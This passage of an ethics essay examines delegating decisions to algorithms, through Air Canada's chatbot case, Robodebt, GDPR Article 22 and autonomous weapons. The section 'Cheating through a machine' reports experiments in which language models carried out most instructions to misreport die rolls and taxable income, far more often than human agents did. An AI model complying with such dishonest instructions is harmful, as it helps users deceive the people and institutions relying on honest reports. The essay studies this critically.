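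Danaher's reply works better for the physician than for the managers. Somebody has to decide how much weight a machine should give a thirty-year difference in age, and Danaher recognises that some systems make such trade-offs harder to ignore. The managers can at least make that decision calmly and in advance, and they should be able to defend it. Delegation also risks "agency laundering", where people use a complicated system to obscure their own part in a harm. Danaher takes an example from Alan Rubel and colleagues, who criticised Facebook for citing the complexity of its algorithms when it denied responsibility for antisemitic advertising categories. Danaher wants people to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before anyone delegates it. This is wise, because a bank that refuses mortgages would also have good reason to call its decisions tragic.

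### When the nearest person takes the blame

Workers have reason to worry that they will be blamed for decisions delegated to AI systems, whereas philosophers worry that nobody will be to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control, which protects the companies that designed and sold it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Danaher gives the example of people who use self-driving cars but have no say in how the cars work.

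Suppose an AI system calculates three hundred doses a shift, a nurse has to approve each one, and one of them kills a patient. If the dose was ten times the normal amount, she should have noticed. If it was slightly too high for a patient with failing kidneys, she would have had to look up his blood tests, and she had about ninety seconds per dose. She had the formal power to reject the dose in both cases, but she had the knowledge that would make blame fair only in the first. The log shows only that she approved the dose, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

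As with the loan officer's two hundred files, an investigator would need to ask who set the number. That person had plenty of control and could easily have calculated the ninety seconds. In a 2019 study for the Council of Europe, Karen Yeung warned that human supervisors can become "largely totemic" figures whose main role is "soaking up fault". If a hospital adds a human approver after an accident, the approver may serve only to take the blame for the next one.

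### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

Courts can avoid some of these difficulties by asking whose system it was. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already flown. Moffatt bought tickets and later claimed the reduction, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

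An Air Canada representative admitted that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline denied that it was liable for them. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The correct information on another page made no difference, since customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another.

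Moffatt won the claim for negligent misrepresentation. To reach this decision, the tribunal had to find that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found that Air Canada as a company had been negligent, meaning it had failed to take reasonable care. The tribunal did not have to work out who was morally to blame, which might have been an employee who wrote the chatbot's text, a supplier, or a manager who never had anyone test it. Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it was. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but *Moffatt* is a good reason to separate them, because a company can be liable for a particular chatbot statement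 that nobody foresaw.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the ruling as an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. The case was also easy, because the sum was small, the error was plain, and the passenger was a customer who had relied on what the company said. The schoolgirl's mother could point to no such error, because the committee told her nothing false and its rule was defensible. Whether she could challenge the decision would depend on other areas of law.

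### Cheating through a machine

Delegation can also attract people who want something wrong and would rather not ask for it directly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a standard measure of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported them for money, earning from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

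In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to instruct a simple program to report for them in one of three ways. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their instructions were about as honest as those in the first study.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Typed in each roll | About 95% |
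| Program following rules | Stated which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports, from honest to all sixes | About 50% |
| Program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how wrong it feels to ask for cheating. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to tell the program to report a two as a six. With the dial, she can ask for profit and let the program misreport the numbers without explicitly telling it to.

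The 15% figure needs some care, though, because the dial had seven settings and only the most accurate one counted as honest. People who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time, and anyone who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues used the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the scale alone doesn't explain the effect.

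In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. The die-roll task showed no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. In a tax task, where the tax went to the Red Cross, they told machines to declare slightly less income, an average of 82.9% compared with 85.0% for human agents.

The human and AI agents differed much more. Human agents fully carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. After a general reminder about honesty, most models still usually cheated in the die-roll task. In the tax task, the same reminder made every model except Llama mostly honest if it came at the end of the user's instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting at the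 end of the instructions worked best in both tasks, but it is hard to add one for every possible kind of cheating. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current agents may refuse more or less often.

A person who turned the dial towards profit could not use a responsibility gap as an excuse, because she controlled the dial and knew that the only way to earn more from a die roll was to lie about it. Outside the laboratory, ignorance is a more convincing excuse. A landlord who tells pricing software to maximise rent can say that he expected it to use honest methods, and sometimes that will be true. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. Requiring the landlord to state what the software may not do would also make that claim harder. He would still lose the protection of a human assistant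 who might refuse to act dishonestly.

People may also delegate a decision just to feel less responsible for it. *Trusting Machines with Morality*, a chapter written with Nora Szech in Hüholt's *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), reports two experiments with 5,639 people. Each participant could direct a donation to a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A for seven, or leave the choice to a delegate. In the first experiment, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was another person. In the second, with American and German samples, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Making the donation real instead of hypothetical raised delegation to AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, but lowered delegation to people from 20.7% to 15.9%.

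Those who delegated felt less responsible, especially when they delegated to AI. Delegating may have caused this, or people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. Hüholt also found that participants rated the AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate a real decision to it, and suggests that they talked themselves into trusting it. However, 44% of those who delegated the first experiment's donation decision to an AI said that it would decide better, while only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Some of them may have been right about the AI, or at least believed what they said. Most participants in both experiments made the choice themselves.

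Other experiments that Hüholt reviews suggest that delegating works as an excuse. In one, people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if she had delegated the task to a machine rather than a person. In another, which involved decisions made jointly with an AI, people held the AI more responsible for their own wrongdoing than for someone else's. An organization that wants its staff to feel responsible could ask them to record why they delegated a decision before they learn its outcome.

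### Someone who grasps what the decision means

All of these arguments concern decisions that go wrong or that someone wants to disown. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a grave decision can wrong a person even if it is correct and the law is clear about who is liable. Her argument rests on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents. Susienka thinks that a judge or doctor shows this respect by bearing the moral weight of a decision, which means understanding what it will do to the particular person's life, endorsing it as their own judgement and telling that person. Reading out a system's conclusion falls short of this and comes close to what Mühlhoff calls moral abdication.

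Susienka doubts that AI could bear this responsibility, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. She also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics, and says we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. That last claim goes too far, since a surgeon who has seen an operation fail nine times in ten has good reason to warn the next patient, and judges also learn from earlier cases. A better version of her objection is that someone should look for whatever the statistics leave out, such as a defendant's sick child.

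The argument is most convincing for a life sentence. The judge has a duty to the man in front of her, and her decision will put him in prison for the rest of his life. Susienka adds that having to apply a law to a person keeps open the question of whether the law is right. A judge who has to send a third petty thief to prison for life may start to protest in public, whereas software would go on applying the rule.

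A human judge doesn't guarantee any of this. By Susienka's standard, a judge who passes sentence without looking up from his papers also fails to bear the weight. She accepts that some people might prefer an AI judge, for example if courts in their country have long treated people like them unfairly, and she would not stop them. The human decision then becomes a right that a defendant can waive. That right would be worth little to a defendant who had to wait two years in jail for a human judge but could have the software's verdict the next day.

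A refused treatment is a harder case. Suppose an insurer won't pay for a drug that might save a woman's life. Whether the drug is likely to work is a factual question, which an AI system may answer better than a doctor. But Susienka says that someone who understands the stakes should make the decision and communicate it. The insurer's reviewer has never met the patient and so has a weaker relationship with her than her own doctor does, but the reviewer can still read the whole file, phone her and give reasons. Like the bank with its loans, the insurer could let software approve treatments and leave refusals to people.

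That arrangement fails when there isn't enough of the drug, because each approval uses up a dose that another patient needs. In that case, Danaher wants to spare the doctor the burden of choosing, while Susienka thinks patients deserve a person who bears it. Both could get part of what they want if doctors helped set the rule in advance, software applied it, and a doctor who could defend the rule told the family the decision. The doctor would not have to choose which patient dies, and the family could still dispute the decision with a doctor.

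How much is at stake in a parking fine depends partly on the driver. Susienka limits her argument to high-stakes decisions, so nobody needs to bear the moral weight of an ordinary fine, and most drivers would rather have a cheap system that reads number plates correctly than an official who weighs each case. But a man may have left his car outside the emergency entrance because his wife had stopped breathing, and a woman who sleeps in her car could lose her home if the council tows it over three unpaid fines. A camera that photographs number plates can't identify these drivers, so the council should give every driver an easy way to reach someone who can cancel the fine.

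## Social control and the power to decide over others

The woman who sleeps in her car depends on the council even in a year when it never tows the car. Suppose she also lives on a benefit, and the agency that pays it has software that can stop her payments at any time, with no explanation or appeal. In six years it has never done so. She didn't delegate anything to the software, so arguments about what people gain or lose by delegating barely apply to her. Whether she is free depends on how freedom is defined.

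### A kind master

Isaiah Berlin defined negative liberty as being able to act without obstruction by others. By that standard the woman is free, because nobody has obstructed her. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, think she isn't. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies their view to algorithms, using Philip Pettit's definition of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices that the other is in a position to make, even if it never interferes.

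The standard example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. The slave still arranges his life around what the master might do. The woman does the same when she turns down a weekend's work that the rules allow, in case the software misreads the payment, and when she doesn't complain about a clerk who is rude to her.

Interference can also happen without domination. In one of Pettit's examples, an alcoholic is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. Similarly, an agency that cuts the woman's benefit under a published rule interferes with her, but it doesn't dominate her if she and other citizens have a say over the rule and she can challenge the cut before an independent tribunal.

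Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that negative liberty can also explain the case of the kind master, because people are less free the more likely others are to interfere with them. In their view, the woman has lost very little freedom if the software is almost certain never to stop her payments. Pettit would say that she shouldn't have to rely on anyone's goodwill. In practice the two views often support the same safeguards, because nobody can estimate how likely the next minister or software update is to change how the agency treats her.

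### Who dominates when software decides

Pettit holds that only an agent with a will can dominate. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) conclude in *Rule by Automation* that governments can reduce domination by replacing officials' discretion with software, which has no will. Their example of discretion is a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Because the standard is vague, whether someone gets searched depends largely on what the officer wants, even if voters approved the law and the person searched can complain afterwards. If software decides instead, people don't have to flatter an official or worry about his mood.

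One objection is that software carries out the will of whoever installed it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a general rule, fixed in advance, still gives officials less power over each person than deciding case by case, and lets people plan. But they accept that a fixed rule isn't enough. They say the people's representatives should also control the system, citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and it should consider only factors everyone can accept as relevant. A bank's loan software may meet none of these conditions, in which case it just serves the bankers' interests.

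The woman on benefits is dominated by whoever could stop her payments tomorrow without having to justify it. If the agency can do this by changing a threshold, the agency dominates her. If a vendor can do it through an update that the agency doesn't understand, the vendor has some of the power, even though her letters never mention it. Hamilton worries about the similar power of social media companies, which operate across borders and change their products faster than states can regulate them.

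If nobody can control an AI system, nobody dominates, in Pettit's sense, the person it makes decisions about, but this does little to improve her position. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Dorothea Gädeke's idea of systemic domination, which needs no dominator. A mugger in a park could overpower a man or a woman, but in a sexist society the law protects the man better, and Gädeke thinks the woman is dominated because of this difference in standing. Benefit recipients can have a lower standing too. In 2016 Australia removed a six-year limit on recovering debts from them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors.

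### The threat of algocracy

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, as prices do in a market and laws do in a bureaucracy. The word is meant to be neutral. The argument about the threat runs:

1. Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand how they are made.
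2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is room. Workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that public decisions could become similarly hard to understand, because governments and companies keep algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers can't explain, and each new system interacts with many older ones.

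Danaher argues that taxpayers need to know more than that an algorithm picks out likely tax evaders. To treat people as moral equals when it coerces them, a state must let them examine the factors it uses against them. Another objection is that the experts who design the algorithms are the real rulers. Danaher answers that even they may not understand the result, and that rule by a small group of experts would also be a threat.

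The first premise sets a high standard. Few citizens understand the tax code, but they can hire an accountant who does, and that may be enough. The argument is therefore most convincing for systems that no expert could explain. Danaher also recognises that these systems have large benefits, such as catching more tax evasion, and would rather look for ways to keep people involved than dismantle the systems. But simple rules can also harm people who can't see them, and an algorithm that mostly did division caused one of the worst failures of automated government.

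### Robodebt

Australia pays many benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, an automated system, known as Robodebt, looked for people whom the government had overpaid. It worked as follows, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021):

1. The system took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period under review.
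2. It compared this average with the earnings she had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the average suggested an overpayment, the system sent her a letter asking her to confirm or correct the figures by a deadline.
4. If she didn't reply, or her documents didn't explain the difference, it assumed that she had earned the average every fortnight and calculated a debt.
5. The government demanded the money, sometimes through private debt collectors.

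Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same every fortnight, but it can produce a false debt when income varies. For example, a woman might be unemployed for 13 fortnights, truthfully report no income and receive $500 each time. If she then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming, her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. The system applies that average to the fortnights when she had no income, and calculates that she should have received $50 instead of $500 in each. It claims back $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

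Many benefit recipients have irregular earnings. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, points out that averaging is particularly unreliable for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

The woman could have cancelled the debt by producing her payslips. But some letters concerned jobs that people had left years earlier, with employers who might have closed. The government left recipients to find these records, although it had the power to demand them itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* observes. For a time, the letters didn't include a phone number. The burden of proof had moved from the state to people who often had little money and no lawyer.

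The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. People told the court about hardship, shame and suicidal thoughts. One mother said her son killed himself after receiving a demand for a debt he did not owe.

By the end of May 2017, a tribunal that reviews government decisions had rejected averaging about 29 times. The government kept using it and did not appeal to a court that could have settled the question. People could contest their debts and win, but their wins did not help anyone else. In November 2019, the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and it later promised to refund what it had collected.

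The first class action added A$112 million. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement that included A$475 million for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what the scheme had collected.

### Software or policy?

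The false debts came from a policy, and a clerk applying it by hand would have produced the same $5,850. Better software could have responded to a mismatch by requesting payslips from the employer, then dropped the matter when the payslips confirmed the woman's story.

People also kept the policy going. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and the Royal Commission found that the proposal ministers approved in 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. When Justice Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that officials had known the system was unlawful and preferred to assume a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were helping to prepare the 2015 proposal. Another had intentionally misled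 the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, who concluded in 2017 that the system complied with the law. The anti-corruption commission cleared four other people and found too little admissible evidence to refer the two officials for prosecution.

Automation made the policy much more harmful by removing most of the work that had limited its scale. Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatches for each year, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report published by Self-Employed Australia. The Australian Government counts 681,292 reviews in the version of the scheme that started in early 2017, or more than ten times as many a year. Averaging probably also appealed to officials because it was easy to automate. Software can divide a year's income by 26, but it can't easily find out what someone earned in a café in 2012.

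In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun says Robodebt was not technically AI and that the Royal Commission's key message was basically that there should have been a human in the loop. A person with the time and authority to reject averaged debts would have helped a great deal, but not one instructed to apply the average.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over many years. A risk model selected claims for closer inspection, and it counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then examined those claims, often without knowing why the model had selected them. Under the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, parents who couldn't prove they had paid a small share of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. Unlike Robodebt,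 which generated debts automatically, the Dutch model mainly selected people for investigation, but human review still didn't protect the parents.

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Bill Shorten (2021), then an Australian opposition politician, complained that no minister had faced any sanction over Robodebt.

### Fewer people who can refuse

An agency has a reason to pursue only the more suspicious cases when every check takes up an officer's time, but it can investigate everyone if checks take almost no time. The same applies to policing. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described an Iranian police app called Nazer, which police officers and approved members of the public use to report vehicles carrying women without a headscarf. The owner then receives a text message warning that the police may impound the vehicle, without an officer having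 to stop the car or argue with the driver.

Automated enforcement also weakens an old check on power. In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt argues that no government has ever relied on violence alone. Even a ruler who governs by torture depends on the obedience of secret police and informers. Arendt thought that only robot soldiers could change this, because they would let one man at a push button destroy whomever he pleased. Governments also need people to carry out less extreme orders, such as sending letters that demand money from people who don't owe it.

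Suppose an unlawful order needs 200 officials to carry it out, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it to a newspaper. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. If five engineers can carry out the order with software, the chance falls to 5%. The software may also carry out orders that people would refuse. In experiments on cheating, Köbis and colleagues found that human agents usually refused to carry out fully dishonest instructions, while language models usually complied.

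Citizens also lose someone to plead with. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* describes the people who run algorithmic systems as disappearing behind an "algorithmic curtain", whereas citizens could at least see the officials of older bureaucracies.

Refusal has never been a reliable check, though. Robodebt ran for more than four years despite the lawyers' advice and the tribunal's decisions, and the Dutch officials mostly followed the rules. The Nazer app still depends on people being willing to report their neighbours, and some evidently are. The UN mission says the authorities installed facial recognition, which doesn't require informants, at the entrance of a university in Tehran.

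### When officials abuse their discretion

Officials who have the discretion to refuse a bad order can also use it to treat people unfairly. An inspector who may waive a fine can take a bribe to do so, and a clerk can deliberately lose the file of a family he dislikes. Danaher discusses Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from such officials. Zarsky suspects that privileged people may prefer human profiling because they expect human profilers to be biased in their favour. Danaher doesn't endorse Zarsky's argument, since programmers can build bias into an algorithm, but he thinks careful design might remove some of that bias.

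Evidence from India suggests that automated checks can reduce corruption. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) studied biometric payment cards for pensions and public employment in Andhra Pradesh, where 157 subdistricts received the cards in random order. The cards reduced the amount of money lost between the government and the intended recipients. In a later trial in Jharkhand, however, the same researchers found that requiring biometric proof for food rations did not by itself reduce losses, and that it cut rations by 10% for people who hadn't previously registered an ID. Both systems verified people's identities without judging what they deserved, so they are only partial evidence about software that makes decisions.

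Automation takes discretion away from many officials and gives more of it to the few who write the rules. When cameras replace traffic police, drivers no longer have to fear that an officer will demand a bribe, but whoever controls the camera database can fine every driver in the city or cancel a friend's fines. This is a good exchange if courts, legislatures and auditors closely watch those few people. Australia's Robodebt scheme was a bad exchange because ministers did not hear about the legal problem, the Ombudsman received false information, and officials could ignore the tribunal.

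### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can still put forward their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. In the third, the law must provide suitable safeguards, but a government that wants to automate its decisions can often write that law itself.

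EU law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word seemed to leave a large gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score that estimates whether someone will repay a loan. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA kept the details secret and argued that only the bank made a decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered who had real authority over the loan, not just the bank's formal authority.

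The court went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

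The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved away from a general prohibition and lets organizations make significant decisions by purely automated means in most cases, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as purely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so having a clerk approve everything the software proposes shouldn't be enough to avoid these duties.

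In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, partly by making clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would abandon the approach of prohibiting such decisions with limited exceptions. A draft compromise between member states then dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. In April 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, was considering a second draft of the wider package. The EU institutions agreed changes to the AI Act in May, but that is a separate law with its own requirements for human oversight (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Unless the EU amends Article 22, the court's broad reading of it stands.

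### A human decision or a correct one

A right to a correct decision that she could contest would have helped the woman with the false debt of $5,850 more than a right to a human decision, because a human could have approved the averaged figure in a minute. To get the debt cancelled, she needed to know how the system had calculated it, and the government should have had to prove that she owed the money.

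A right to contest decisions also has to help people who don't use it, as the tribunal's rulings would have done if officials had acted on them from the start. The Royal Commission recommended that the benefits agency alert senior officials to tribunal cases that raise important legal issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant social security decisions. It also asked the government to consider making the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and giving a public body the power to audit them. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

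A human decision is more valuable when the system has applied the rule correctly but the rule doesn't suit the case, as with the man who parked outside the emergency entrance because his wife had stopped breathing. Another reason to keep people involved, according to Sparks and Jayaram, is that a citizen can blame an official, who may feel the blame and act differently next time, whereas she can only criticise software. They are unsure whether democracy needs this kind of blame. It matters less for a small overpayment than for a prison sentence, and it does no good if the official has no power to change anything.

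Appeals also don't help people who never make them. Someone who is ill, sleeps in her car or can't read an official letter may pay a debt she doesn't owe, however good the tribunal is. The most useful rule for her would stop the agency from taking any money until it has checked what she earned each fortnight.

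## Security and decisions to use force

Security is one of the best reasons to let machines decide, because a warship with a missile on its way doesn't have the time that a benefits agency has to check what someone earned. Delegation also endangers security. A machine with authority to fire may kill the wrong people, and one with access to a company's accounts gives thieves something new to take over.

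### Speed and fear

Suppose a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile 27 kilometres away. The missile will arrive in 90 seconds if it travels at 300 metres a second, or in 30 seconds at 900 metres a second. In that time the crew would have to notice it, rule out a friendly aircraft, choose a weapon and fire, perhaps at several missiles at once. Some ships therefore carry defences that fire automatically once an officer switches them on. The officer still decides to use force, but makes that decision in advance and for a type of target.

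Companies defending their networks have a similar problem, since an intruder's program can spread in the time it takes to wake an engineer. Software that disconnects a computer it judges to be infected usually does little harm when it is wrong, because the engineer can reconnect the computer in the morning. Software that counterattacks is much riskier, because the attack may be coming from a hospital's computer that the intruder has also broken into.

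Machines may also make fewer mistakes than frightened people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that soldiers sometimes shoot too early to save their own lives, whereas a robot can wait to see whether an approaching person is armed. *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) notes that some people expect such weapons to make war more ethical.

Machines don't panic, so automating decisions to use force could prevent some human errors. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. They thought it was diving at them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. But machines also misclassify things. In 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British jet as an incoming missile, and its crew, who had very little time to question this, fired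 and killed two airmen. A fault in the software can also affect every battery that runs it.

### Recommending, selecting and firing

A targeting system recommends a target when it lists a building as a likely headquarters and an officer decides whether to strike. It selects a target when the officer has approved only a category, such as missile launchers in a certain valley before noon, and the system picks the vehicles. Carrying out the attack is a separate step. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates an officer entered carries out an attack without selecting the target.

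UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A system that only recommends targets falls outside this definition, even if officers approve every target it lists. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a system can have real authority over who dies while the officers keep formal authority. A treaty that uses this definition could therefore leave out much of the targeting software armies already use.

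### If rivals delegate

Many people who dislike autonomous weapons still think their country needs them. Their argument runs:

1. If a state's rivals let machines decide when to use force, its own forces will be slower unless it does the same.
2. Slower forces lose.
3. Nobody can stop the rivals from delegating.
4. So the state must delegate too.

Slower forces lose in missile defence because a late shot is useless. Speed matters less in a bombing campaign because the attacker often chooses when to strike, and hitting the wrong buildings faster only wastes missiles and makes enemies.

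The argument also leaves out the harm from mistakes. Let *g* be what a state gains by being faster than a rival that keeps people in charge, *l* what it loses by being slower than a rival that has delegated, and *c* the expected harm from its own machines' errors, including a war that nobody wanted. Delegating is the better choice if *g > c* when the rival keeps people in charge, and if *l > c* when the rival has delegated.

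If *g* and *l* both exceed *c*, each state will delegate whatever the other does. They end up equally fast but both bear the cost *c*, so both would have been better off if neither had delegated. If only *l* exceeds *c*, each would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so, and an agreement could last. If *c* exceeds both, a state has no reason to delegate just because its rival does. The competition argument depends on *c* being small, but nobody has good evidence of how large it is.

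States can't easily stop rivals from delegating decisions to use force to AI, because a drone that needs an operator's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and an army could remove the requirement overnight. Still, in 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, although those were probably easier to give up because armies had less use for them.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too broad. A rival's fast missiles are a reason to automate missile defence, but not to let software choose which houses in a city to bomb.

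### Letting a machine decide whom to kill

The philosopher Linda Eggert uses "autonomised harming" for cases where an algorithm rather than a person decides whether to harm someone, and whom. Eggert asks what could be wrong with this apart from the amount of harm it does. One answer is that machines lack moral receptiveness, which means noticing the moral features of a situation, reasoning about how they bear on each other, and wanting to get the decision right. We wouldn't appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, and Eggert thinks we similarly owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents who can want to do the right thing. Some soldiers can't want this either, but Eggert replies that this is a reason to be careful about which people we trust and doesn't make machines more suitable.

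Eggert also argues that autonomous weapons should be held to stricter rules than soldiers. A terrified conscript who shoots a civilian in the dark may be partly excused, but a machine does not act out of fear or under duress. So showing that a weapon behaves as well as an average soldier would not be enough.

The dignity objection is that a person killed by a machine dies without anyone having considered whether he, in particular, should live. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, compare autonomous weapons with the history of systematic killing and argue that these weapons encourage people to devalue those they target and weaken the moral agency of those who kill. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, notes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1954 that people might come to think it better to leave hard moral decisions to machines.

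Much ordinary killing in war is no more personal than killing by an autonomous weapon, which is a difficulty for the dignity objection. A gunner who shells a trench ten kilometres away knows nothing about the men in it. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, asks whether autonomous weapons deserve special repugnance, and the dignity objection has to explain why they do when artillery doesn't. Perhaps the best explanation is that somebody chose to shell that trench and could have called it off on seeing a white flag, while a weapon that searches for people who match a profile may have nobody watching.

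Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that potential victims are owed the lowest risk of wrongful death. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly kill 10 out of every 10,000 drivers, and a machine would wrongly kill 4. A driver who doesn't know whether she will be among those killed has good reason to prefer the machine, even if being killed by a soldier would respect her dignity more.

But the total number of deaths doesn't show who bears the risk. If all 4 victims are among the 500 people who drive white pickup trucks, which the machine tends to mistake for military vehicles, those drivers' risk is 0.8%. Under the soldiers, whose mistakes were spread evenly, it was 0.1%. The machine kills six fewer people overall, but pickup drivers are eight times as likely to die. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend the use of such weapons, but not on the basis of the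 total. They think the crucial question is whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly, not whether someone is responsible for each death.

Eggert recognises a conflict between reducing harm and being able to hold someone to account for it. Eggert thinks it would be perverse to prefer more deaths just so that there is somebody to blame. The victims' families could still get compensation, since that doesn't require blame.

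A machine may sometimes be allowed to do what a person may not. Francis and Karhu point out in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that programmers often don't know who will gain or lose from their choices. For example, a defence system might steer the wreckage of a missile away from the larger of two villages and towards the smaller. An officer who did this by hand would be sending it towards particular families. But if the programmers write the rule before anyone knows where missiles will fall, it may lower the risk for everyone in the region. Eggert worries that this kind of reasoning could let people make a wrong act permissible just by having a machine do it.

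The lowest-risk reply seems to me the right principle for any crew shooting down missiles, because the target isn't a person and delay can kill people on the ship.

The case for letting a weapon decide when to use force is much weaker when the target might be a civilian, because that case depends on evidence that the weapon makes fewer mistakes than people do in the conditions where an army will use it. Enemies will also try to fool the weapon, for example by driving the kind of car it ignores.

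### Maven and the school in Minab

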